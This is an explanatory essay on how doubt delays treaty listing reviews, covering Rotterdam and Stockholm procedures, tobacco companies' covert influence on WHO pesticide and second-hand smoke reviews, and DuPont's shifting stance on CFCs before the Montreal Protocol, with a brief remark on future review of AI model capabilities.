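# Manufactured doubt in treaty listing reviews: tobacco, asbestos, fluorinated chemicals and AI

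## How treaties decide what to list, and where doubt can delay them

In 2006 the governments that belong to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on international trade in hazardous chemicals, agreed that chrysotile asbestos met the treaty's criteria for control. In 2025 it was still not on the treaty's list. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that follows United Nations environmental talks, reports in *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) that many governments spoke in favor of listing it at their meeting that May, six opposed it, and the item went onto the agenda of the next meeting.

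Listing a substance means adding it to an annex of a treaty so that the treaty's controls apply to it. This lets governments control new substances without negotiating a new agreement for each one. A review committee of experts examines each nominated substance and recommends whether to list it, and the conference of the parties (COP), the meeting of the treaty's member governments, makes the final decision. Until then, producers can sell the substance free of the treaty's controls, so a company that expects to lose from a listing gains from every extra year of review. It can prolong the review by making the evidence look weaker than it is. No treaty yet lists the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models, but a committee that reviewed them would face a similar problem because AI developers hold much of the evidence.

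### The Rotterdam procedure

After a chemical is listed under the Rotterdam Convention, each party has nine months to declare whether it consents to imports, refuses them, or accepts them on conditions, according to the treaty text annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 19 December 2002* (2003). The listing itself does not ban the chemical. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with each party's import decision. A government that refuses imports must also end domestic production of the chemical for domestic use, which makes it hard to use the procedure to protect local manufacturers.

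The procedure starts when a government bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment. The government must notify the treaty's secretariat within 90 days of the measure taking effect. The notification covers the chemical's properties and uses, the reasons for the measure and any risk evaluation behind it, and the secretariat has six months to check that it is complete. The process goes no further until complete notifications have arrived from two of the treaty's geographic regions, so bans by several neighbouring countries may not be enough. (A developing country can propose a listing directly, on its own, for a pesticide formulation that causes severe harm in use.) Governments supply the data at this stage, and a company calling for more data has most to gain by pressing its national regulator, because a regulator that waits for another study issues no ban and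 the government then has no measure to report.

The notifications then go to the Chemical Review Committee, whose members are experts designated by governments. In September 2026 it was due to consider up to 22 of them, on eight chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee* (2026). The committee has to establish that the notifying government acted to protect health or the environment, and that it relied on a risk evaluation that used recognised scientific methods and reflected conditions in that country. It does not decide afresh whether the chemical is dangerous. It also considers whether the measure reduced risk or could be expected to, whether the reasons for it apply outside a limited area, and whether international trade in the chemical continues. An opponent can therefore attack a notification by asking for better evidence on how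 people in that country use the chemical, without disputing any toxicology. If the objection succeeds and the remaining notifications all come from one region, the case for listing fails.

Members try to agree on a recommendation by consensus, but two thirds of those voting can adopt one as a last resort. For each chemical it recommends, the committee drafts a decision guidance document to inform importing governments about the chemical, its uses and the national measures against it. The recommendation and the draft document then go to the COP.

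The rule is different at the COP, which can add a chemical to Annex III, the treaty's list, only by consensus, so one formal objection from a government blocks the decision. By contrast, parties can amend the treaty's articles by a three-fourths vote if efforts at consensus fail. In 2023 supporters of listing the blocked chemicals tried to use that vote to create a new annex for them, and fell just short. At the 2025 meeting, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, parties agreed on two pesticide listings and failed to agree on eight other items. Opponents of listing iprodione, mercury and paraquat denied that these met the criteria. Opponents of listing acetochlor, a pesticide, blocked it even though the parties had agreed at an earlier meeting that it met every requirement, and they also objected to further talks in a smaller group. At this last stage, a request for more evidence gives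 a government a respectable reason for its objection, although the rule does not require one.

### The Stockholm procedure

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 goes further than controlling imports. It covers persistent organic pollutants, which are harmful chemicals that last in the environment, build up in living tissue and travel far from where people use them. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B and reduce the unintentional release of those in Annex C. The review also requires more science than Rotterdam's. Article 8 divides it into screening, a risk profile, a risk management evaluation and the COP's decision (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2001).

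Any party can propose a chemical, and it supplies the evidence for screening. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, a group of 31 experts nominated by governments, checks that evidence for persistence, accumulation in organisms, long-range transport and adverse effects. A serious gap in any one of the four can lead the committee to set the proposal aside. The party may resubmit it, and if the committee sets it aside again, the COP can decide to send it forward anyway. Because the committee meets once a year, an opponent who finds a gap at this stage probably delays the proposal by at least a year, but perhaps not by much more.

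To complete the risk profile, the committee has to judge whether long-range transport of the chemical is likely to cause harm serious enough to warrant global action. It invites information from governments and from observers, who include trade associations and environmental groups, and then circulates a draft for comment. Governments ask their own companies and researchers, as the United Kingdom did with its *Call for comments on a revised draft risk profile* (2026). Interested parties gain most from requesting further studies at this stage, because harm in remote places is hard to measure and someone can nearly always name a study that nobody has done. The negotiators foresaw this, and Article 8 provides that "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding," but the clause sets no deadline. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals,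 spent ten years under review before the committee recommended listing them, partly because so many industries used them.

The risk management evaluation covers control measures, their costs and alternatives to the chemical. Much of the information has to come from industry, and it often arrives late. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) reports that makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices told the committee in 2025 that they struggle to learn which chemicals their suppliers use. Some members could not tell whether the gaps came from poor outreach or from industries that preferred not to take part. At this stage, an interested party can win an exemption, which allows a use to continue after the listing, usually for a fixed time. One way to get an exemption is to ask for more time to study alternatives. Staying silent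 during the review can also work, because a government can bring a late request straight to the COP, where nobody has time to test it.

The COP must take account of the committee's recommendation, including any scientific uncertainty, and decide "in a precautionary manner". Under Articles 21 and 22 of the convention, parties must make every effort to reach consensus, and if they fail, three fourths of those present and voting can adopt the listing. Some parties can opt out of a new listing, and others have declared that no new listing binds them until they opt in. In 2025 the COP listed all three chemicals before it, with more exemptions than the committee had recommended. It also reopened the earlier listing of UV-328, a plastics additive, to permit a use in aircraft sealants.

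By the autumn of 2025 the COP had listed all 22 pollutants the committee had recommended. The voting rule helps explain the difference from Rotterdam, because a government that knows it can lose a vote has less reason to hold out. But exemptions and opt-outs also make a Stockholm listing easier to accept, and some of the hardest disputes take place earlier, inside the committee, where they can take years that the count of 22 does not reflect.

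### Who pays for an unresolved doubt

The evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence must be before a body may act. The higher the standard, the more of the remaining doubts become reasons not to list. The burden of proof determines who loses if those doubts persist. If supporters of a listing carry it, the chemical stays uncontrolled and exposed people bear the risk, whereas if opponents carry it, controls begin and producers bear the cost.

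Members of the Stockholm committee argued over both in October 2025. They were reviewing a draft risk profile for brominated dioxins and furans, a family of toxic by-products that form when people burn waste or recycle certain plastics. In theory the family includes up to 4,200 compounds, many of which have no toxicity data. The drafters filled the gaps by "read-across", which means inferring the effects of an untested substance from those of a similar one, in this case the chlorinated dioxins already on the Stockholm list.

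Xuezhi Xiao, a member from China, and Amit Raj, a member from India, found the evidence unconvincing. Xiao called the information fragmented and wanted studies of cancer in humans and proof that local sources had not caused the contamination. Xiao also argued that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the proposal to advance. Nosiku Munyinda, a member from Zambia, instead asked the objectors for evidence that the substances did not meet the criteria. Fifteen members supported a compromise to adopt the profile and keep collecting data. Xiao rejected any vote, and the chair postponed the decision for a year. The committee can vote, and over a decade earlier it had used majority votes at all three of its stages to advance endosulfan, a pesticide.

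Article 8 supports Munyinda on the standard of proof, since it requires only that harm be likely and rules out demands for full certainty. It is less clear on the burden of proof, because someone has to show that a proposal meets the criteria before it can proceed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 3 October 2025* (2025) summed up the last day with the question "How much data is needed for science to be 'scientific' enough?" The treaty secretariat's own statement, the BRS Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), said the experts agreed that the substances met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants and disagreed only on whether global controls were warranted.

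The request that came with the delay may matter more than the delay itself. The committee asked for evidence on the link between long-range transport and harm to humans. In earlier reviews it had usually judged transport and toxicity separately and inferred the risk from the two together. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026), one member could recall only one pollutant for which the link had been conclusively shown, and a participant feared that future reviews would have to show it. If they did, the standard of evidence would rise without any amendment to the treaty. The committee was due to consider a revised draft in September 2026, the Bulletin reported.

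### Five causes of delay

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates to delay or weaken regulation. An honest toxicologist and a paid advocate may ask for the same additional study in a meeting, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of what they knew and wanted, such as internal documents, contracts or payment records. Making a new demand each time an earlier one is met suggests manufactured doubt, but it is weaker evidence because honest sceptics also find new problems when they look at new data.

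Some delay comes from honest scientific disagreement, when competent people read incomplete evidence differently. The dispute over brominated dioxins looks mostly like this. Nobody deliberately makes or trades these substances, and the scientist who presented the draft conceded that the data were fragmented. Still, some participants suspected that the real obstacle was possible later controls on the brominated flame retardants that give rise to the dioxins. Those flame retardants do have manufacturers, which is a reason to ask about motives but not evidence that anyone exaggerated.

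Withheld data cause delay differently, because everyone except the holder has a real reason for doubt. An expert who has never seen a company's animal studies may ask for more research in good faith. The Stockholm text offers limited help. Under Article 9, health and safety information cannot be treated as confidential, but Article 8 only has the committee "invite" information, and neither article directly requires producers to hand over what they have. Missing data are not always withheld, as the aircraft and car makers' trouble with their suppliers shows. A company that hides its own results while publicly calling for more research is both withholding data and manufacturing doubt.

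A government may accept that a chemical is harmful but still oppose listing it for economic reasons, because its farmers use it or its factories export it. A Rotterdam Convention (2023) brochure on the proposed new annex described parties that opposed listings on these grounds, even though trade in a listed chemical can continue with the importer's consent. When a government states an economic objection openly, other parties can negotiate over exemptions or help in finding substitutes. But they may spend years addressing toxicity if the government presents its objection as a scientific doubt. This counts as manufactured doubt if the government knows the doubt is exaggerated.

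Under the consensus rule, one government can veto a listing that nearly every other party supports, whether its motive is economic, scientific or political. The useful test of the rule's effect is whether a delay would have survived a majority vote. The 2025 delay in listing chrysotile probably would not have, since six parties opposed the listing and many supported it. The COP had accepted in 2006 that chrysotile met the listing criteria, and neither more studies nor stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the experts would have removed the six governments' power to block it.

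## Tobacco companies and international scientific reviews, 1954 to 2000

Around 1990, cigarette companies set out to influence two international scientific reviews, one of a group of fungicides that farmers spray on tobacco and the other of the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. No treaty committee was considering tobacco for listing at the time, and neither review could ban anything, but governments and standard-setting bodies base rules on such work, much as a conference of the parties relies on its review committee. Lawsuits in the United States later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal papers, which show what they wanted from each review and whom they paid. Such evidence is usually missing when someone asks for another study, and its availability here is a large part of why later industries are so often compared with tobacco.

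### The research committee and the memo

Research published in a leading medical journal in 1950 confirmed a link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the largest US cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024), Hill persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. By paying for research, they could draw more attention to sceptical scientists and reassure smokers. The public would see a controversy even if the scientists were sincere and nobody falsified a result. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until litigation settlements closed it in the late 1990s (*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free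 World's scientific outputs*, 2023).

In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, wrote that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts that the public had already absorbed. The memo concerned public opinion and does not show that any particular study was dishonest. Better evidence of bad faith comes from Braun and colleagues, who write that as late as 1999 the companies maintained that the health hazards of smoking were unproven, although some of their own scientists privately disagreed.

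### A fungicide review with a hidden sponsor

Ethylene bisdithiocarbamates (EBDCs) are fungicides that growers use on many food crops. On tobacco they control blue mould, a disease that had destroyed three quarters of the European crop in past epidemics. EBDCs break down into ethylene thiourea (ETU), partly when food is stored or cooked. In the 1980s the National Toxicology Program, a US government testing programme, fed ETU to rats and mice. Liver tumours developed in 4 of 50 female mice that received no ETU, 44 of 50 on a lower dose, and 48 of 50 on the highest dose.

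The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called ETU a probable human carcinogen in December 1989. It had concluded that ETU is genotoxic (damages genetic material) and could find no threshold dose below which ETU causes no cancer. The fungicides' manufacturers had already withdrawn 42 of their 55 food uses in the United States, along with the use on tobacco.

Tobacco companies feared that other governments would follow the EPA. The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), a panel of scientists that the World Health Organization (WHO) runs with the United Nations' food agency, was best placed to prevent that. The panel sets an acceptable daily intake for each pesticide, the amount a person can safely consume every day for life. International food standards build on that figure, and since 1995 a country that bans a pesticide those standards allow may have to defend the ban under world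 trade rules. The panel's guidelines did not allow it to set an acceptable intake for a genotoxic chemical with no threshold. If the JMPR had agreed with the EPA on both points, the manufacturers might have stopped making the fungicides altogether.

CORESTA, a research organisation whose members came largely from tobacco companies, set up a committee on farm chemicals in October 1989. The next year it hired Gaston Vettorazzi, a toxicologist who had been the JMPR's technical secretary at the World Health Organization (WHO) until 1988. The fullest account of what followed is WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), the report of an outside inquiry that preceded the tobacco treaty's rules on industry influence. One official wrote to Vettorazzi that some CORESTA board members worried an honest review might turn out badly and they would "make the rope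 to hang ourselves". Vettorazzi replied that the fear was preposterous.

Vettorazzi's draft concluded that ETU was not genotoxic. He argued that it caused thyroid tumours by disturbing hormones, so a safe threshold existed. He at first left out the National Toxicology Program's results, saying that no international body had validated them. Company scientists urged him to add them, and then told him he had overstated ETU's safety. Helmut Reif of Philip Morris wrote that calling ETU non-carcinogenic was "too strong" in light of the feeding studies. The sponsor's edits made the text more cautious and also more persuasive. The revised version acknowledged the liver tumours but attributed them to hormones without citing experimental evidence. It left out an earlier WHO review's finding that ETU can combine with nitrites in an acid environment such as the stomach to form a far more genotoxic compound.

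In January 1992 the CORESTA board allowed Vettorazzi to send his reviews to the JMPR, provided that CORESTA's name did not appear. He also offered to work for the panel. Its secretariat was short of money, and John Herrman, the WHO official in charge, accepted without asking who would pay. Herrman assumed that pesticide manufacturers were paying, but it was CORESTA. *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations* (McDaniel, Solomon and Malone, 2005) puts the sum at $100,000 a year, while the World Health Organization inquiry put it at about $100,000 for the eighteen months to the end of 1993.

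The scientist who drafted the JMPR's working paper on ETU received Vettorazzi's reviews. When the panel met in September 1993, copies were in the room, and Vettorazzi attended as a temporary adviser who could speak but not vote. Herrman's letter of invitation stated that he was attending as an international expert and represented no organisation. McDaniel and colleagues report that the panel decided ETU was not genotoxic and doubled the acceptable daily intake from 0.002 to 0.004 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. CORESTA's board called the outcome "a very positive result for the industry" and gave Vettorazzi a new contract. He and seven co-authors later published a journal article that praised the new standards. His proposal to CORESTA had priced the article at $15,400, and the published version did not mention CORESTA.

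CORESTA wanted the panel to decide, because an acceptable intake would keep the fungicides on sale. A producer facing a treaty listing usually benefits from delay instead. Both can use the same methods, because a paid expert with a hidden sponsor can argue for delay as easily as for approval.

### What the fungicide papers leave open

The papers prove that tobacco companies singled out the review, paid a man who worked inside it, approved his text and concealed their part, but they do not prove that the money changed the decision. Vettorazzi told the inquiry that he had formed his opinion of ETU before CORESTA hired him, and the inquiry found no sign that he had deliberately altered it for his client. He was unapologetic about the secrecy: "I had so many other clients, why should I say CORESTA?" He also denied that CORESTA had paid him to write the journal article, although his progress reports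 to CORESTA listed it as part of his work.

Herrman was "astonished" to learn who had been paying Vettorazzi, but he stood by the result. He said Vettorazzi was one of 15 to 20 scientists on the toxicology side and had no part in the decisions. Penelope Fenner-Crisp, the EPA scientist who was the meeting's rapporteur, agreed that Vettorazzi had not swayed the voting members. She also said the JMPR had long given less weight to liver tumours than the EPA did, which is a plausible innocent explanation for the result. The panel's guidelines advised against classing a chemical as a likely human carcinogen on mouse liver tumours alone, because tumours of a kind that often arises spontaneously in the test animals are weak evidence.

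That explanation has gaps. Liver tumours were not common among the untreated mice in this experiment; only 4 of 50 developed them. The panel's published monograph gave one paragraph to its finding on genotoxicity, did not discuss the nitrite problem and did not explain how a threshold was consistent with tumours outside the thyroid. Vettorazzi's reviews had much the same omissions. The panel may have followed him, or he, as its former secretary, may have reasoned as its members always had. Drafts and minutes might have shown which, but the World Health Organization (WHO) kept no minutes and discarded working papers after a few years. The WHO inquiry therefore declined to say whether Vettorazzi had contributed to a wrong decision, and recommended that independent experts review the standard.

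McDaniel and colleagues conclude that the industry altered the outcome. The ETU record alone does not support so firm a claim. Their evidence is stronger for phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco and grain. In 1998 the EPA proposed to cut the permitted level in workplace air from 0.3 to 0.03 parts per million. A coalition that included R.J. Reynolds, another cigarette company, hired a consulting firm headed by a former EPA official to argue that one of the agency's safety factors was unnecessary. An EPA toxicologist wrote that the available data did not support the argument. The agency nevertheless moved to 0.1 and then back to 0.3. Influence is much easier to infer here because the agency's positions before and after the lobbying are on record, as is its own scientist's objection, although the researchers could not obtain notes of the meetings.

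### The second-hand smoke study

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, began a case-control study in 1988 to find out whether other people's smoke causes lung cancer. The study compared the past exposures of 650 lung cancer patients with those of 1,542 people without the disease, recruited at 12 centres in seven European countries. None of the participants had ever smoked. Interviewers asked about their lifetime exposure to smoke at home and at work. They also asked about diet, air pollution and workplace carcinogens, which might otherwise have explained a difference between the two groups.

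Philip Morris learned of the IARC study and feared that it would speed up smoking restrictions in Europe, as an EPA risk assessment had done in the United States. The company's aims, set out in a 1993 memo, were to delay the study or its release, affect the wording of its conclusions, neutralise any damaging results and counteract their effect on policy. It then formed a task force with five competitors. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco, described the campaign in *The Lancet* in 2000 and put the cost of the IARC study at $2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend the same amount in one year, and up to $4 million on research.

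The task force first looked for a way to reach the study through the governments that funded IARC, but gave up. It had more success with the scientists. Some of its consultants were open about their ties, but others were not, and IARC's investigators knew one of them, Giuseppe Lojacono, only as a colleague and former professor of public health. Such contacts gave the companies estimates of the results years before publication. Paolo Boffetta, who coordinated the study, told the World Health Organization inquiry that many of the consultants' reports were exaggerated or invented, and that one meeting they described never happened. Consultants had reason to impress the clients who paid them, so the industry's files show what the companies attempted more reliably than what they achieved.

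Between 1993 and 1997 the companies also paid for about 15 studies of how much smoke non-smokers breathe, many in cities where IARC had centres. R.J. Reynolds designed a similar large American study, the 16 Cities Study, and its staff did the fieldwork and laboratory analysis. The study concluded that non-smokers were exposed to more smoke at home than at work, and the industry used it to oppose a federal rule against smoking in workplaces. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, found that neither the presentations to the regulator nor the published paper disclosed the full extent of R.J. Reynolds's role.

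The companies' main scientific objection to the IARC study was reasonable. Some people who say they have never smoked are former smokers, and they are more likely than others to be married to smokers. Attributing their cancers to second-hand smoke would inflate the estimated risk, so company consultants urged IARC to adjust its figures downward. IARC examined the problem and made no adjustment because it judged the error very small. Ong and Glantz pointed to an error in the other direction, which Boffetta accepted as possible. Many people in the "unexposed" group had probably breathed some smoke in public places, which would have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. The inquiry concluded that the campaign neither stopped the study nor altered its findings.

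### From "not significant" to "no risk"

In early 1998, before the full paper was out, IARC printed a short summary of the results in its biennial report. People married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer than people without such exposure (a relative risk of 1.16). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values consistent with the data, ran from 0.93 to 1.44. The figures for exposure at work were almost the same.

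Because the interval includes 1.0, which would mean no effect, the result was not statistically significant, and the study could not by itself rule out chance. It could not rule out a 44% increase either. The best estimate was 16%, and an increase of about 35% fitted the data as well as no increase at all. Earlier studies had found similar risks, which is a reason to take the estimate seriously that no single interval can show. (How the size of a study affects its power to detect a risk belongs with the other ways in which research can mislead.)

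British American Tobacco (BAT) issued a press release calling the risk from passive smoking "either non-existent or too small to be measured at a meaningful level." On 8 March the *Sunday Telegraph* ran the headline "Passive smoking doesn't cause cancer – official" and accused WHO of withholding the study. The full report was awaiting publication in a scientific journal, where it appeared that October. WHO issued its own release on 9 March, but its tobacco programme had not known that IARC was about to print the summary and had prepared no response. The companies had rehearsed theirs in a simulation two years earlier. The story spread, and in Bangladesh BAT sent the article to a newspaper that refused cigarette advertisements, according to The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*.

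BAT defended its reading by citing an earlier IARC paper's warning that relative risks below 2.0 may reflect an undetected bias. Philip Morris prepared a similar argument for the National Toxicology Program, which was deciding whether to put second-hand smoke on the US government's list of known human carcinogens. The company's reasoning was that the programme's rules required human evidence, and that this evidence was insufficient because the IARC study showed no significant association. Philip Morris was treating one inconclusive study as if it cancelled out the others. The programme listed second-hand smoke in 2000.

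An IARC monograph, the agency's formal judgment on whether something causes cancer, would have carried more weight than a single study. Outside advisers recommended one on second-hand smoke in 1993, but IARC did not act on the recommendation, and the advisers' 1998 list did not include the subject. The inquiry found no evidence that the companies were responsible. Boffetta suggested that the topic may have seemed less urgent because a 1986 monograph on smoking had already touched on it. IARC evaluated second-hand smoke in 2002 and classified it as carcinogenic to humans.

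### "Good epidemiology practices"

The companies also tried to change the standard of evidence. From 1994 to 2000, a series of seminars in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China promoted "good epidemiology practices", a proposed code for studies of disease in human populations. Philip Morris had a connection to all of the seminars, although they seemed independent and involved other industries, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy undermine unwelcome research* (2001), a university release on a paper by Ong and Glantz. Much of such a code could be sensible, since epidemiologists disagree about how to conduct and report studies, but the companies hoped to add a rule that regulators should disregard any relative risk below 2.0.

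A relative risk of 2.0 means that exposure doubles the chance of disease. Second-hand smoke multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3, so the 2.0 threshold would have excluded nearly all the evidence against it. *The Science for Profit Model* (2021) traces the companies' criteria to guidelines from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body whose members also had reason to want a high threshold. Most people are exposed to pollutants in air, water and food at low doses, which seldom double the risk of a disease. The comparison group has usually had some exposure too, which further narrows the measured difference.

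Small relative risks can mean many deaths when exposure is widespread. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and 30% of the population has an exposure with a relative risk of 1.3, that exposure accounts for about 8,300 of the deaths. Another exposure that triples the risk but affects only one person in a thousand accounts for about 200. Under the proposed threshold, a regulator could have acted only on the second exposure.

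One argument for caution about small relative risks is that a modest bias, such as a few misreported smoking histories, can produce a spurious relative risk of 1.2 much more easily than one of 10. The earlier IARC paper had given roughly this warning. This is a reason to look for bias and check whether different studies agree, but a fixed cut-off would reject a relative risk of 1.2 even after researchers had done both.

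The industry's own doubts did as much as outside criticism to stop the plan. Company officials realised that epidemiologists would not accept the 2.0 rule and that a new code might not apply to studies already under way, including IARC's. Some also feared that better studies would hurt them, or that fixed rules would prevent them from raising objections they had not yet thought of. According to the World Health Organization inquiry, they apparently dropped the plan to use the code against the IARC study before carrying it out, although the seminars continued. A company that sincerely wanted more reliable research would have had little reason to fear such a code, so these officials' fears are some of the clearest evidence that the campaign had a different aim.

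## Chlorofluorocarbon producers and the Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1992

Tobacco companies were still disputing the harm of smoking in 1999, almost half a century after the first strong evidence. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fought new controls for only about twelve years before supporting a treaty to limit their own product. These gases were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. The largest producer was DuPont, an American chemical company that sold CFCs as Freon and had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

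Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone to form chlorine monoxide, then loses the oxygen and can react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer and crop damage. This was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

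DuPont's vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that year that the idea was "purely speculative with no concrete evidence having been developed to support it", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other producers spent $3 million to $5 million on studies by academic scientists, while DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people.

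### What DuPont promised

On 30 June 1975 DuPont promised in a *New York Times* advertisement to stop making any chlorofluorocarbons shown by "reputable evidence" to "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer". It gave Congress a similar assurance. DuPont did not specify how much ozone would have to disappear, whether a calculation could count as evidence, or who would judge what was reputable.

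DuPont's later conduct suggests that it wanted evidence of a measured loss of ozone. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the dispute, the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed the hypothesis in 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. DuPont kept producing CFCs. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company's strategy, records that a later Academy report predicted a 16% fall in ozone, but that in 1979 the company was still objecting that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected" and that every figure rested on uncertain projections.

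Waiting for a measurement of ozone loss was risky because CFCs last so long that a larger loss would be unavoidable by the time anyone could detect one. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) quotes an estimate by Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy, that even if all emissions stopped at once, the loss of ozone would roughly double over the next decade or two, and recovery would then take 50 to 100 years.

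American consumers had already turned away from CFC aerosols when the government banned most of them in 1978. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending controls to other uses, and DuPont helped to found a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. Some of the doubt was therefore honest, because independent scientists had moved towards the companies' position, which never happened with smoking. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

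### The reversals of 1986 and 1988

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica vanished each spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in light of renewed growth in CFC production. Nearly every scenario they tested led to a significant loss of ozone. They advised capping world production at its existing level, and DuPont's senior managers agreed.

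DuPont said in a statement circulated in September 1986 that it now considered it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" and supported a United Nations protocol to do so. The company still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that the uncertainties were large. It had earlier justified waiting by arguing that any ozone loss would be gradual and that research would settle the question fairly soon. By 1986 it expected the research to take many more years, perhaps decades, which removed the second reason for delay and made the continuing uncertainty a reason to support controls.

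Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998. Soon afterwards, research aircraft detected chlorine monoxide in the Antarctic ozone hole, which was strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. Three US senators wrote to DuPont in February 1988 to remind the company of its promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

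The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists with McFarland as its only industry member, published its report on 15 March. It found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. This was almost exactly the evidence DuPont had been asking for since the 1970s, a measured loss over populated areas. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

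DuPont set no date that day for ending production, and it was still making CFCs in 1995. According to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, it had by then cut its output for sale by 75% from the 1986 level, and it argued that customers and the US government wanted the remaining output.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to the science, and one of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week it was made. New evidence is a good explanation for the timing, because little else changed in the three weeks after Heckert's letter. It explains DuPont's actions in 1986 less well, because the company wrote that year that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone, and the cause of the Antarctic hole was unknown.

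The threat of American rules was more pressing in 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs and won a settlement that required the agency to decide on domestic production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* reports that the administration knew US companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone faced a ban. US producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American action on aerosols, while European rivals went on selling. Steed and the head of the Alliance believed that strict domestic rules were coming unless the industry acted. A treaty would at least apply to everyone, and DuPont expected it to be milder than what the EPA wanted.

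Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and too many factories made them. Smith puts DuPont's after-tax operating income from CFCs at 1.6% of sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the engineering skill to make them. But customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were available, so only regulation could create a market for substitutes.

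Gareau reports that Parson doubts DuPont accepted the Protocol to increase its profits. The substitutes were commercially risky, and in the early 1990s producers were still complaining that the substitutes did not work perfectly. DuPont's spending partly supports this argument. According to Smith, DuPont spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s, and its research budget for them rose to the company's normal level only after governments had signed the Protocol. In 1986 it had promising compounds but needed about five years to bring them to market.

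The political scientist Karen Litfin offers a way to reconcile these accounts. In her view, whether substitutes were "available" depended on whether companies expected regulation, because nobody would invest in developing them otherwise. The behaviour of European producers fits this. They had access to the same science in 1986, but they faced less pressure at home, still sold large amounts of CFCs for aerosols, and would accept only a cap that left room for growth.

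*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) challenges the assumption that science drives policy in such cases. The events of March 1988 suggest that the science had some influence, but they do not settle the matter, because DuPont's managers also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules sooner.

### How the Protocol tightens its controls

The 1987 cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer, but governments had given themselves a quick way to deepen them. Under Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), expert panels must review the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics at least every four years. Based on those reviews, the parties can "adjust" the controls on any substance already on the Protocol's lists. Proposals must reach them six months before the meeting. The parties must first try for consensus,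 and if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, with no right to opt out, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

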